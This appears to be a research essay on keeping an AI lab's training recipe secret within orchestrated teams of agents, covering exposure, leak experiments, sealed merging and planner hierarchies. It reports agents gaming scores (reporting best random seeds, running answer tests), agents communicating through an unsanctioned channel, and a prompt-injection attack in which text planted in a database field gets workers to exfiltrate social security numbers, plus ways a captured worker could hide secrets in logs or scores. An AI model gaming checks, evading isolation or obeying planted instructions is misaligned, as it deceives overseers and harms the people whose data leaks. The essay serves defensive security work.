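Cheating would also be harder to notice. A score usually stands in for something the laboratory can't measure directly, and Akhbari points out that the more candidates a search compares, the more likely the winner's score is to overstate its quality. Some agents in the Automated Alignment Researcher ran many versions of a method with different random numbers and reported only the best. Others exploited the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem was often right. On coding problems, some ran the tests that were supposed to check the answers. A planner that knows only the score, and not the purpose behind it, might miss that such a method is worthless and tell every worker to copy it.

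Hiding the purpose would also do little to protect the recipe. By the end, the orchestrator would have read all 12 components, and it could probably guess from the training data and the tests that the project was about programming. The laboratory might still want to hide the purpose if that were secret too, for example because it would reveal an unannounced product, but to protect the methods it would have to keep them out of the handoffs.

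### A manager that sees only scores

In a stricter arrangement, workers label their changes with letters and send the manager nothing but scores. Suppose the manager sees these results:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 60 |
| Change A | 63 |
| Change B | 64 |
| Changes A and B | 60 |

If the two changes were independent, the last run should have scored about 67, so the manager can tell that they interfere with each other. It can order repeats to check that the difference isn't noise, and decide to use only change B. That would be a good decision if the laboratory wanted the best setting available today.

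But the manager can't tell why the changes cancel out. Perhaps A is a data mixture with more difficult text, and B is a schedule that starts with a high learning rate. The high rate might work well on easy text but make training unstable on difficult text. An orchestrator that knew this would try B with a lower starting rate and might get the full 67, but the manager doesn't know that B has a starting rate.

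The manager could instead test combinations of changes without knowing what the changes are. With 12 possible changes, there are 66 pairs and 4,096 combinations in all. Even if the manager tried every combination, it would never find a solution that required altering one of the changes. This kind of search is practical if a run takes a minute, but not if it takes a week on thousands of chips.

The leukaemia experiments in the Co-Scientist study show that scoring drugs separately can be misleading. Gottweis and colleagues first tested drugs individually on two lines of cancer cells. Pinometostat did not halve the growth of either line at any dose tested, so a manager looking for the best single drugs would have dropped it. Yet in one of the lines, KG-1a, pinometostat and venetoclax worked better together than their separate effects would predict.

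Another combination, of three drugs, was synergistic in the other line, MOLM-13, but in KG-1a the drugs mostly worked against each other. Gottweis and colleagues suspect this is related to a mutation that makes KG-1a cells resistant to treatment. A manager with only the scores could have avoided the combination in KG-1a, but would have had no reason to check other cells for the same mutation.

The manager could get help without learning the methods by asking a new worker to read about changes A and B, find out why they conflict, and send back a revised version of B under a new letter. That worker would have an exposure of 2/12, and the manager would still know only scores. I think the thought experiment's most useful lesson for a laboratory is that diagnosis requires somebody to see the parts that interact, but not necessarily the others.

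### Headlines and working detail

One objection to the fourth premise is that a manager usually knows a project's main findings but not its working detail. An orchestrator might know that removing duplicate paragraphs worked better than removing duplicate pages, without having seen the thousands of lines of code that do it. Knowing only the main findings may not be enough to reproduce the result.

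Glia, another system in Akhbari's comparison, has a manager of roughly this kind. Glia designs software that distributes requests among the chips serving a language model. A researcher agent writes the code and runs the simulations. A supervisor reads the task and the researcher's outputs, asks questions and points out neglected directions, but it has no tools and cannot see the code. An attacker who captured this supervisor would probably learn which ideas worked but still have to write the software.

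How much protection this gives depends on how hard the rest is to work out. Co-Scientist's best-known result can be stated in one sentence. Microbiologists had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread among many species of bacteria. Given only a little background, Co-Scientist proposed as its top hypothesis that these pieces interact with the tails of various viruses that infect bacteria, which was what the microbiologists had found. A rival who overheard that hypothesis wouldn't have the microbiologists' evidence, but would know what to look for.

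In the drug experiments too, the name of the compound is most of the secret. Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, which nobody had tried against this leukaemia. It halved the growth of KG-1a cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemic control cells. Those figures are working detail, but anyone who knew the compound and the disease could measure them in a few days with a standard test at eight concentrations. Similarly, experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism in AI could leak in a phone call.

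Summaries can also be more useful than the raw material. Engram, a successor to Glia, runs one agent after another and gives each new agent an archive of code, scores and logs, along with a digest of what earlier agents tried, learned and recommended. Akhbari reports that removing the digest hurt performance more than removing the archive. This is only indirect evidence about thieves, because Engram's agents were continuing their own project and had a simulator to test their ideas. But a thief with chips and capable agents would be in much the same position.

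The objection is therefore strongest for recipes that are long, depend on many tuned settings and are hard to rediscover, such as a large data-processing pipeline. It fails for a compact idea that a competent team could get working in a few days. Many recipes contain both, and an orchestrator that sees only the main ideas may have the most valuable component and very little of the rest.

A manager may also find it hard to rely only on summaries. When two changes conflict, the quickest way to find out why is to open the code or ask for the exact settings. If the manager does this for a different pair of changes each week, its lifetime exposure will keep growing.

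### When one reader has to know everything

If an orchestrator uses its understanding of the work's content to set tasks in light of other agents' findings, work out why experiments failed and fit the parts together, it will necessarily learn at least the main points of the whole recipe. For a compact recipe, knowing the main points amounts in practice to knowing all of it. A rule that kept this information from the orchestrator would also stop it from doing part of its job.

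Dividing the work doesn't by itself require an agent that knows the whole. Co-Scientist's supervisor hands out tasks without reading the hypotheses, and AIRA₂ leaves the choice of what to improve to software. But both systems put a great deal of knowledge in one place, whether in the meta-review agent, the workers or a shared database. A laboratory that splits up the orchestrator's jobs has to check which parts of the system now hold the knowledge.

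How far the laboratory can reduce the largest exposure depends on how many components somebody has to understand together. Suppose that in the 12-component recipe, data interacts only with optimisation, and architecture only with post-training. Two integrators could then handle one pair of areas each, with an exposure of 6/12. But if a change in any area could disrupt all the others, somebody might have to read all 12 components to find the cause of a problem. The laboratory may not know which of these cases applies until the research is well under way.

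## What experiments show about leaks in orchestrated teams

An orchestrator's knowledge can leak in two ways. An outsider might reach it through a worker, since workers read web pages, code libraries and other material that outsiders can write. The orchestrator might also tell workers more than they need to know. Researchers have tested both using personnel files, patient records and invented company reports, but never a secret research recipe.

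### Reaching the orchestrator through a worker

Naik and colleagues built a small office system in which an orchestrator takes employees' questions and passes them to two workers. One worker looks things up in a staff database, and the other sends emails. The database has a public table, with facts such as each person's department, and a private table with social security numbers. The database worker can open the private table only if the person asking has permission. For anyone else, the table is hidden from the worker, so an attacker without permission can't get the numbers by asking, however the request is worded.

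But the attacker may be able to insert text into the public table, for instance in a department's name field. Later, a manager with permission asks an innocent question, such as which department Mark works in. The database worker reads the attacker's text along with the answer and treats it as an instruction. It fetches the social security numbers and tells the orchestrator that they must be sent to a certain email address. The orchestrator then has the email worker send them.

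Each agent in this chain stays within its permissions. The access control also works correctly, because it checks the orchestrator's permission, and the orchestrator has it. The failure occurs because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and can mistake one for the other. Once the worker has made that mistake, the orchestrator receives only a report from its own worker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this kind of failure a *confused deputy*, in which an agent without permission to do something gets another agent to do it. It notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a request.

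Naik and colleagues tested five models, at first using the same model for all three agents. They wrote ten attacks, each with one version for an attacker who knows how the database is organised and one for an attacker who doesn't. With five innocent questions, three sizes of database and ten repetitions, this came to 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a theft only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table shows the average number of questions it took to produce one theft, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

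| Model | Attacker knows the database | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 (smallest database only) | no thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no thefts | no thefts |

Four of the five models were therefore vulnerable to at least one attack, although o4-mini leaked only once in 3,000 runs. Even a rate that low would be worrying in a busy system. Naik and colleagues calculate that one theft per 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days if everybody asks one question a day and the questions bring up the attacker's text.

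Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on the setup. In another version, Naik and colleagues removed the email worker, and the attacker tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table. The model leaked about once every 78 questions with the smallest database and once every 450 to 500 with the larger ones. The researchers suspect that its safety training had made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular, but they didn't test this.

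A strong, closely guarded orchestrator is not enough to protect a team if the workers that read outside material are easy to fool. When Naik and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in charge of cheaper GPT-4.1 mini workers, a theft succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker workers paraphrased the attacker's instruction, so the suspicious wording never reached the orchestrator. When the models swapped roles, thefts were much rarer, and four of the six conditions had none.

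In the 12-component project, the worker that removes duplicate web pages routinely reads text written by outsiders. An instruction planted in that text could reach the orchestrator through the worker's handoff. The database worker in the experiment had to fetch the secret first, but a research orchestrator may already have all 12 components in its context, which would save the attacker a step. The attacker would still need a way to get the components out, such as a worker that can send messages or search the web.

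The rates in the table are not reliable estimates for a research laboratory. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising planted instructions. Social security numbers are also unusually easy to steal, because an agent can fetch the whole list with one command. A recipe scattered over several handoffs would take more work to collect, unless the final settings were already in one file.

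### Telling each worker only what it needs

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can divide information among workers. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team with two to six roles and lists 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model plays the main agent. In one task it chooses which pieces each role should get, and in another it writes the instructions for each role. The prompt tells it to give each role only the information that role needs. In a software team, for example, the coder needs the goal and the public tests. Any private tests have to stay with the reviewer, because a coder who had seen them could write code that passes them without solving the problem.

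One piece in every scenario is a *distractor*, a tip about writing good prompts. It may be useful to the main agent, but no worker needs it. *Distractor leakage* is the average number of roles per scenario that receive the tip anyway. *Overall leakage* is the average number of times per scenario that a role receives any piece it doesn't need, including the distractor. Sun and colleagues report both averages as percentages, which makes them easy to misread. For example, if a model gives two unneeded pieces to one role and three to another in one scenario, and makes no mistakes in a second, its overall leakage across the two scenarios is 250%.

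GPT-5.5 had the best score, with 2.3% distractor leakage and 49.1% overall leakage in the first task. It misplaced a piece of information about once in every two scenarios, but 96% of the pieces it handed out went to a role that needed them.

The table compares it with some of the other 32 models. An answer is perfect if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

| Model | Perfect answers, both tasks | Distractor leakage, first task | Overall leakage, first task |
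|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 2.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 42.3% | 88.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.4% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8% | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| Average of 33 models | 17.2% | 71.6% | 217.9% |

Subtracting distractor leakage from overall leakage shows how often a model gave one role's information to another. For GPT-5.5 the difference is 46.8 percentage points, or about 103 mistakes in 220 answers. For Claude Fable 5 it is 1.3 points, or about three. Claude Fable 5 kept the roles' information apart much better than GPT-5.5, although it gave perfect answers only half as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an even smaller difference, but it left out more than a third of the information the roles needed, while Claude Fable 5 left out less than 5%.

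Both kinds of mistake could matter for a recipe. If the orchestrator gives the learning-rate worker the best data mixture, it has passed one worker's component to another. The distractor is more like background that only the orchestrator needs, such as the reason for the project or the plan for the next round. GPT-5.5 was good at withholding that kind of information and Claude Fable 5 wasn't, but neither model did everything a laboratory would want.

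Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Terra gave perfect answers 42.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.7%, both well below GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 25.7%. In the first task, Sol gave the distractor to about one role per scenario. The results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

Models also withheld shared background from between 12% and 45% of the roles that needed it, depending on the team and the role. An orchestrator can therefore tell a worker too much about another worker's task and too little about the worker's own. When Sun and colleagues added three distractors (pieces of irrelevant material) to each scenario, the average overall leakage of six models rose to 122.3%. A research orchestrator that has read weeks of handoffs has far more irrelevant material in its context.

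The study's five authors decided what information each role needed. They checked one another's decisions but didn't compare them with anyone else's. They also tested only the first set of instructions, which no workers acted on. In research, most of the incentive to share too much probably comes later, when the orchestrator has results from one worker that might help another.

### What agents put in their messages

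Sun and colleagues told the models to be economical, but nothing in the scenarios was confidential. A model might take more care with a patient's diagnosis than with a tip about prompts. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested models with sensitive records in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario contains 29 private facts, but the task requires only three of them. For instance, to schedule an appointment, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

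El Yagoubi and colleagues had five models carry out each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. They checked the final answer, the messages between the agents and the agents' shared memory, and counted a leak in each one that contained at least one private fact the task didn't require. In the 4,979 valid pairs of runs, the final answer leaked 43.2% of the time with a single agent and 27.2% of the time with two. But the messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of the runs, and the shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of the runs, private facts leaked inside the team but not in the final answer, so somebody who checked only the final answer would have missed the leak.

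Every model leaked more often in messages between agents than in final answers. GPT-4o had the widest gap, with leaks in 17.2% of its answers and 76.8% of its messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of answers and 28.1% of messages, and Mistral Large leaked most, in 47.5% and 96.2%. One likely reason is that agents tend to pass on the full context of a task when they delegate it, while developers train models to be careful mainly about what they tell users.

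Half the scenarios involved an attack, but attacks made almost no difference to how often messages leaked. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues also found lower rates, between 28% and 35%, in a smaller test of four popular software frameworks without attacks. They attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but their own breakdown doesn't fit that explanation well. Differences between the scenarios or setups seem more likely to explain it.

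In a separate test, asking the agents to protect privacy cut leaks in their final answers from 48% to 19%, but cut leaks in their messages to each other only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output stopped nearly all the leaks there but none in the messages.

A filter on the messages themselves worked much better. In 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues removed every private fact that the receiving agent wasn't supposed to have, and internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The task completion rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A stricter rule against sharing any sensitive information lowered the completion rate much more, to between 35% and 65% in another 50 scenarios.

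This filter depended on a list, prepared in advance, of the facts each task required. Experts can draw up such a list for scheduling an appointment, but a research laboratory may learn only after a failed experiment that the learning-rate worker needs to know about the data mixture. A filter would also have to recognise reworded information, because 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified were paraphrases. A recommendation of "a gentler start because the text is harder" contains no exact setting but reveals something about both the schedule and the data.

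The coordinator and worker in this experiment belonged to the same system, and in most cases no outsider saw the message, so a leak here is not the same as a theft. The extra facts do give an attacker more places to look. The leak rates don't show how much each worker learned, because one unnecessary fact counted the same as 26. The experiment also used models that are now old and a team of only two.

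### What web searches give away

A research agent can reveal secrets to outsiders through its web searches, because the search company and anybody with access to the logs can see its queries. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an observer could learn this way. The researchers wrote 1,001 chains of questions, most of which require an agent to go back and forth between an invented company's private documents and public web pages.

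In one example, an agent tries to find out how much the online traffic of a company called Lee's Market grew in 2020. It searches the web twice, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. Its next question is about something else but contains the figure 15%, so the agent puts the figure in a search query. No single query links the figure to Lee's Market, but an observer who has seen all three can work out that the company's online traffic grew by 15%.

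Gurung and colleagues gave only the queries to a language model that played the observer. They counted a leak if the observer recovered at least part of a private fact, either unprompted or in answer to a question. Six open models leaked in 9.7% to 42.9% of the tasks. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate and also solved the most tasks, so a capable agent doesn't have to leak much. A privacy warning cut its rate to 1.9%, but StepFun 3.5 Flash stayed at about 40% even with the warning.

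Training had a larger effect. When Gurung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, solely on finding the right documents, it solved 59.3% of the chains instead of 48.7%, but its leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. It had learned to search more, which gave the observer more queries to draw on. They then trained another copy with an added penalty for revealing queries. That copy solved 58.1% of the chains and leaked in only 6.5%. It still searched more than the original model, but it named the company and quoted exact figures much less often. The experiment suggests that a laboratory could train its agents to reveal less in their searches with little loss in performance, and that training agents purely for success may make them reveal more.

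The penalty was better at hiding private facts than at hiding what the agent was trying to find out. Gurung and colleagues checked 100 chains using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the observer. It recovered private facts from 14.3% of the carefully trained agent's chains, compared with 52.0% for the original model, but it still guessed the research question in 75.7% of the trained agent's chains. For an AI laboratory, the question may be the valuable part, as the compound's name was in Co-Scientist's leukaemia experiments.

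These rates are high partly because Gurung and colleagues kept questions that tempted agents to put private facts in their searches, and because their observer saw every query in the right order. A real observer might see only some of the queries, mixed with those from other projects. But each agent in the experiment worked alone, so Gurung and colleagues didn't test how much more an observer could learn by combining the queries of all the workers in a laboratory.

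### Applying the results to a recipe

Workers become more useful to an attacker when an orchestrator tells them more than they need to know. Suppose each of the 12 workers in the invented project needs one component and receives 100 pieces of information over the project. At GPT-5.5's rate in the first PerspectiveGap task, the worker wouldn't need about four of them. If each of those four revealed a different additional component, the worker's exposure would grow from 1/12 to 5/12. An attacker could then get the full recipe by capturing as few as three workers instead of all 12. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured whether the rate stays the same in a long project or how much of a recipe a typical unneeded piece would reveal.

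Workers may also exchange information without going through the orchestrator. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments communicated through an unsanctioned channel, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of work by METR and Redwood Research.

The experiments therefore give a laboratory good reason to check the messages inside a team as well as what leaves it, and to assume that a worker's handoff may contain an outsider's instructions. They provide much less evidence about how likely a recipe is to escape. None of the four experiments put a secret recipe in an orchestrator's context and had an attacker try to extract it through a worker. None measured how much of a recipe workers accumulate over many rounds, when the orchestrator has to pass on results to make progress. None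 tested whether a thief could reproduce a result from the leaked fragments, which would matter most to a rival.

A laboratory could study these questions safely with a made-up recipe. It could give an orchestrator 12 invented components, let it run a few weeks of simulated research with a dozen workers, and plant instructions in some of the web pages they read. It could then count the components, including paraphrased ones, in each worker's context and in every outgoing message. It could also give the leaked fragments to a separate agent and measure how much of the recipe it could rebuild. Repeating the experiment with a filter on the messages would show how much the filter improves secrecy and how much it slows the research.

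## Merging the parts by software

A laboratory could keep a recipe from its orchestrator by having ordinary software merge the parts. Each worker would submit its component to a program, which would combine all 12 and start the training run without any agent seeing more than its own part.

Programmers already use software to merge their work, often faster than anyone could read it. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, built a system for its agents that takes in about 1,000 sets of changes per second at its peak. But ordinary merging software isn't designed to hide each author's part from the others, and people who can add to a shared project can usually read all of it.

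To merge secret parts, a laboratory would have to fix the interfaces in advance, meaning the exact form each component must take. For a learning-rate schedule, the interface might be a table with one rate for every thousand training steps. The laboratory would also need an automatic check that distinguishes good components from bad ones, because nobody else will read them, and a place to merge them where agents can't look. The best-documented examples of such merging come from mathematics. When Anthropic's agents twice proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, they had fixed interfaces and an almost perfect check, but they could also read each other's work.

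### Checking a proof in pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents *formalized* a version of it, which means they wrote out every step in Lean, a language that a computer can check.

Lean can check a proof in pieces. Suppose a team wants to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. One worker writes a short proof that assumes two simpler statements, that *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1) and that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Lean confirms that the theorem follows from these statements. Two other workers can then prove the statements without seeing the first worker's proof or knowing how they will be used.

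*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) describes an open platform that organises large proofs in this way. The platform keeps each statement separate from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after posting it. An agent can prove a statement without downloading the theorem that depends on it. Once every statement under a theorem has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved, so merging the pieces doesn't require anyone to learn more than they already know.

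However, Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, a person has to approve a project's main statements before the agents start. An agent that sees only the Lean code, and so can't simply repeat the intended meaning, translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source. A laboratory could check its interfaces similarly, using a reviewer that knows nothing about the rest of the project.

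The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean show a very short, false proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A mathematician would have suspected such a short proof, but a merging program accepts whatever passes the check. Using a second, separately written checker makes this kind of mistake less likely, and Anthropic used one on its finished proof.

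### Eleven days on Prove2Me

Anthropic's first formalization took dozens of agents 11 days in August 2026, and the company published it in September. The finished proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me gave them a shared graph of statements, which they used to decide what to prove next. A researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise.

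Agents could find out that the proof was complete without reading all of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the last open statement was proved at about 10 p.m. on 17 August, and the theorems above it closed within seconds. Several agents looked up the theorem's status and learned that they had succeeded. Because the platform had checked each proof only against the statements directly beneath it, the team then rebuilt everything outside the platform as a single project. That build fails if any step is missing or if the theorem relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

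The agents still read a good deal of each other's work. They usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. On the ninth day, they corrected a false statement and finished the branch that contained it less than three hours later. On the eleventh day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another worked through an example and found that the lemma failed. Planning also required some understanding of the mathematics. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but a second noticed that its proof depended on a result that was expected to take months.

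The merging program couldn't have done any of this. But an agent can correct a few statements in a proof without knowing all of it, so a secret project could allow such repairs without creating a full holder, as long as different agents made them.

Working separately also led to a lot of repetition. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. In a secret research project, where workers can't search each other's results, two workers might spend a week of computing time on the same failed experiment.

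Prove2Me would have to keep its statements visible even if it hid the proofs, because agents use the statements to find work. The statements would reveal much of the plan, and a thief with capable agents might fill in the rest. The interfaces of a training recipe can reveal less. For example, a rival could learn that the schedule is a table with one rate for every thousand steps without learning any of the rates.

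### A thousand agents with one repository

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second experiment, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof without Prove2Me in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) and produced a proof one-seventh as long. But Anthropic had given them 47 lemmas from the first formalization, so the comparison doesn't show how much the larger team or the different tools helped.

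The agents received a fixed list of 60 statements, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. The lead divided the work but didn't have to check and combine the proofs itself. Agents submitted their proofs to the main branch of a shared Git repository, which tracks changes to files, and an automatic grader checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

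Anthropic restricted the agents' contact with the outside world much more than their contact with each other. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit beforehand, and a monitor later reviewed the agents' actions. But Martin describes the repository as part of every agent's working environment. A helper might have had only one lemma in its context, but it probably had permission to read nearly the entire proof.

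This arrangement was sensible for a theorem whose proof Anthropic had already published. With a secret recipe, it would have given an attacker 1,000 possible targets, each holding the full recipe.

Neither project tested whether the agents could have managed with less access. The early failures suggest that agents need to know which tasks are open, who is working on them and what is already finished. A laboratory could show them this while hiding the contents of the finished components, much as Co-Scientist's supervisor can work from counts and ratings without reading hypotheses.

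### Sealing the parts until the run starts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list one such measure, *just-in-time coalescing of insight data into workloads*. The software that prepares a job assembles the sensitive components only when the job runs, and afterwards removes the assembled version or restricts access to it. This leaves fewer lasting copies to steal and shortens the time that a complete one exists. They place the measure at the third of their five security levels, but don't report a test of it or discuss how to apply it to teams of AI agents.

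One way to do this for the 12-component recipe would be to use a *protected computing environment*, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that other programs and even the machine's administrator can't normally read it. The merge could go as follows:

1. Each worker encrypts its finished component with a public key and puts it in a store. The worker can add files to the store but can't read them. Only a separate key service has the private keys that open the files.
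2. The laboratory starts the merging program in the protected environment. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it.
3. The key service compares the fingerprint with that of the version the laboratory approved. If they match, it sends the private keys to the environment.
4. The program opens the components, checks their form, writes the training instructions and starts the run.
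5. When the run ends, the program reports a score and deletes the instructions.

People can inspect every line of the merging program before approving it, because it doesn't contain any of the recipe. The orchestrator can order runs and compare scores, but it can't open the components.

"Just in time" may still mean several weeks for a large training run. The laboratory could reduce the exposure by running each stage as a separate job. Preparing the data would take three components, training the base model six (architecture and optimisation), and post-training the last three. No job would then need more than six of the recipe's twelve components, although the training job would also have the prepared data, which reveals something about the mixture. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a separate encryption key for each compartment, so that somebody who steals one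 key can't open the other compartments.

They also want an alarm to go off when somebody repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. The merging program does this every time it runs, so the laboratory would have to make an exception for it. An attacker would then have good reason to take over the program's account.

### What hardware isolation can guarantee

If a protected environment works as intended, other software on the machine can't read its contents, and the key service can verify which program it is dealing with. An attacker who takes control of the orchestrator or steals an ordinary administrator's password gets only encrypted files.

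But the hardware can't verify that the approved program is safe. A careless programmer might have it write the full training instructions to an error log whenever a run crashes. The components are a greater danger, because some of them are code. An attacker who has captured the worker that removes duplicate pages could add a few lines to its script. If the script runs in the same environment as the other components, those lines could copy the other components into a log or hide them in the digits of a score. The altered script might pass every automatic test, because it would still remove duplicates correctly.

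The laboratory could make this harder by accepting tables of settings instead of code wherever possible, running each script in its own environment, and releasing only a few rounded numbers. These restrictions would also give the researchers less information when something goes wrong.

Hardware isolation is also weaker against someone with access to the machine. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected environments, for example by timing the processor's operations or attaching equipment to the memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore combine memory encryption with other measures, such as tamper sensors on the server racks. At their highest level, sensitive workloads run only on system software mathematically proved to behave as specified. These protections are harder to apply to a large training run, which uses thousands of chips, because the laboratory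 has to protect every chip that handles part of the recipe and the connections between them.

Finally, the trained model has to leave the environment for anyone to use it, and its weights may reveal some of the methods that produced it.

### The store holds the whole recipe

A store that contains all 12 components is a full holder, even if nobody opens it, and so is every worker with permission to read it.

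The earlier four-period project, in which each instance has a 1% chance of capture per period, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose an attacker can reach an open store only through a worker. For the sealed store, suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance per period of breaking into the protected environment or the key service, and can then open every component in the store. All these numbers are invented.

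| Arrangement | Chance of losing the full recipe |
|---|---|
| One orchestrator reads every handoff | 3.9% |
| Open store, same 12 workers throughout | 38% |
| Open store, three new workers each period | 3.0% |
| Sealed store | 0.4% |

With 12 permanent workers, the attacker has 48 chances to capture one that will eventually be able to read everything, so the risk is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. If each worker ends after one period, only the last three ever have access to a complete store, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Removing the orchestrator while leaving the store open therefore reduces the risk only slightly if the workers are temporary, and greatly increases it if they are permanent.

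The sealed store's advantage depends entirely on the assumption that it is harder to break into than an agent. If the chance of a break-in were 1% per period instead of 0.1%, the risk would be 3.9%, the same as with the orchestrator. The calculation also ignores shared failures, such as a stolen password that lets an attacker approve a new merging program.

A worker can use the contents of a sealed store without seeing them. The worker testing learning-rate schedules, for example, needs to find the one that suits the best data mixture. It can submit a schedule to the protected environment, which tests it with the sealed data and returns a score. The worker's exposure stays close to 1/12 unless it can infer something about the data from many such scores.

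### When the whole run fails

Training recipes have no equivalent of Lean's guarantee that a theorem is proved once all the statements beneath it are. Components that did best in their own tests can still work badly together, and often the only real check is to train a model with all of them. This may take hours on a small model, but a problem may appear only in a full-size run, and a laboratory can't afford many of those.

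Suppose the model's errors jump on the ninth day of training. The cause may be a batch of corrupted documents or a learning rate that is too high for this architecture. Software can try the standard remedies without showing anybody the recipe. It can go back to the last saved copy of the model, skip the batch or lower the rate. If none of this works, it can replace one component at a time with an older version and start again.

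That search would take up to 12 more runs. It might show that the data mixture conflicts with the schedule, but someone would still have to read both components to work out how to keep the benefits of each, as was true with the manager that saw only scores. If the cause were less clear, the investigator might have to read several more components. An agent that investigated every failure could end up knowing as much as the orchestrator that the software was supposed to replace.

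Merging by software is most useful for components that can be tested separately. A program can check that a faster version of a calculation gives the same answers as the old one, within a set margin. It can also test a filter for duplicate pages on pages where the laboratory already knows which are duplicates, although this doesn't prove that removing duplicates will improve the model. The data mixture and the learning-rate schedule are much less suitable, because how well each works depends on the other and on the rest of the recipe. If five of the 12 components had reliable checks, an integrator could leave those five sealed and would need to read at most the other seven.

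## Several levels of planners

Even with a good merging program, somebody has to read the components that affect one another. A laboratory could divide that reading among several planners arranged in a tree. In the 12-component project, four *sub-planners* would each take one area: data, architecture, optimisation or post-training. A sub-planner would instruct the workers in its area, read their three handoffs in full and send a short summary to a *root planner*, which would decide what the project should try next. Each sub-planner would hold 3/12 of the recipe, and the root would hold only what the summaries contained.

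Many agent systems already send information upward like this, mainly to save space in the main agent's context. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes one for checking regulatory compliance. Its main agent might tell a sub-agent to read one exhibit and list every capital expenditure from 2022 to 2024. The sub-agent may run many searches, but only its final answer enters the main agent's context.

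A tree of planners protects a recipe only if the summaries leave out the valuable parts and the sub-planners can work without reading about each other's areas. Software engineers have thought about the second condition for more than fifty years.

### Dividing a project by what each part hides

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program. The program takes lines of text, makes extra versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically.

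The first design followed the order of processing. One module (a part of the program that a separate team could write) read the lines, another made the extra versions, and others sorted and printed them. All of them worked directly on the stored text, so every author had to know exactly how it was laid out in memory. If the layout changed, every module had to change.

In the second design, only the person who wrote a storage module needed to know the layout. The other modules called a function to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line 40. A programmer could then change the layout by editing one module. Parnas called the principle behind this design *information hiding*. Each module hides one design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works.

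The data sub-planner could do something similar by supplying a function that returns the next batch of training text, already cleaned and mixed. The optimisation workers could use it to train test models without being told the mixture. But they could also print the batches and estimate the mixture from them, so the laboratory would have to run the function where the workers couldn't read its output.

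Parnas wanted programs to be easier to change. According to *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a blog summary of a paper he wrote in 1971, he argued that good programmers use whatever they know, including accidental facts about other people's modules, which ties the modules together in ways nobody planned. His remedy was that a programmer "should not possess information that he should not use". He thought restrictions inside a development group were far more important than restrictions on competitors, and joked that most of the information in a system document would only harm a competitor who used it. In a comment on the summary, he said he would still give other developers documentation of the interface instead of the code.

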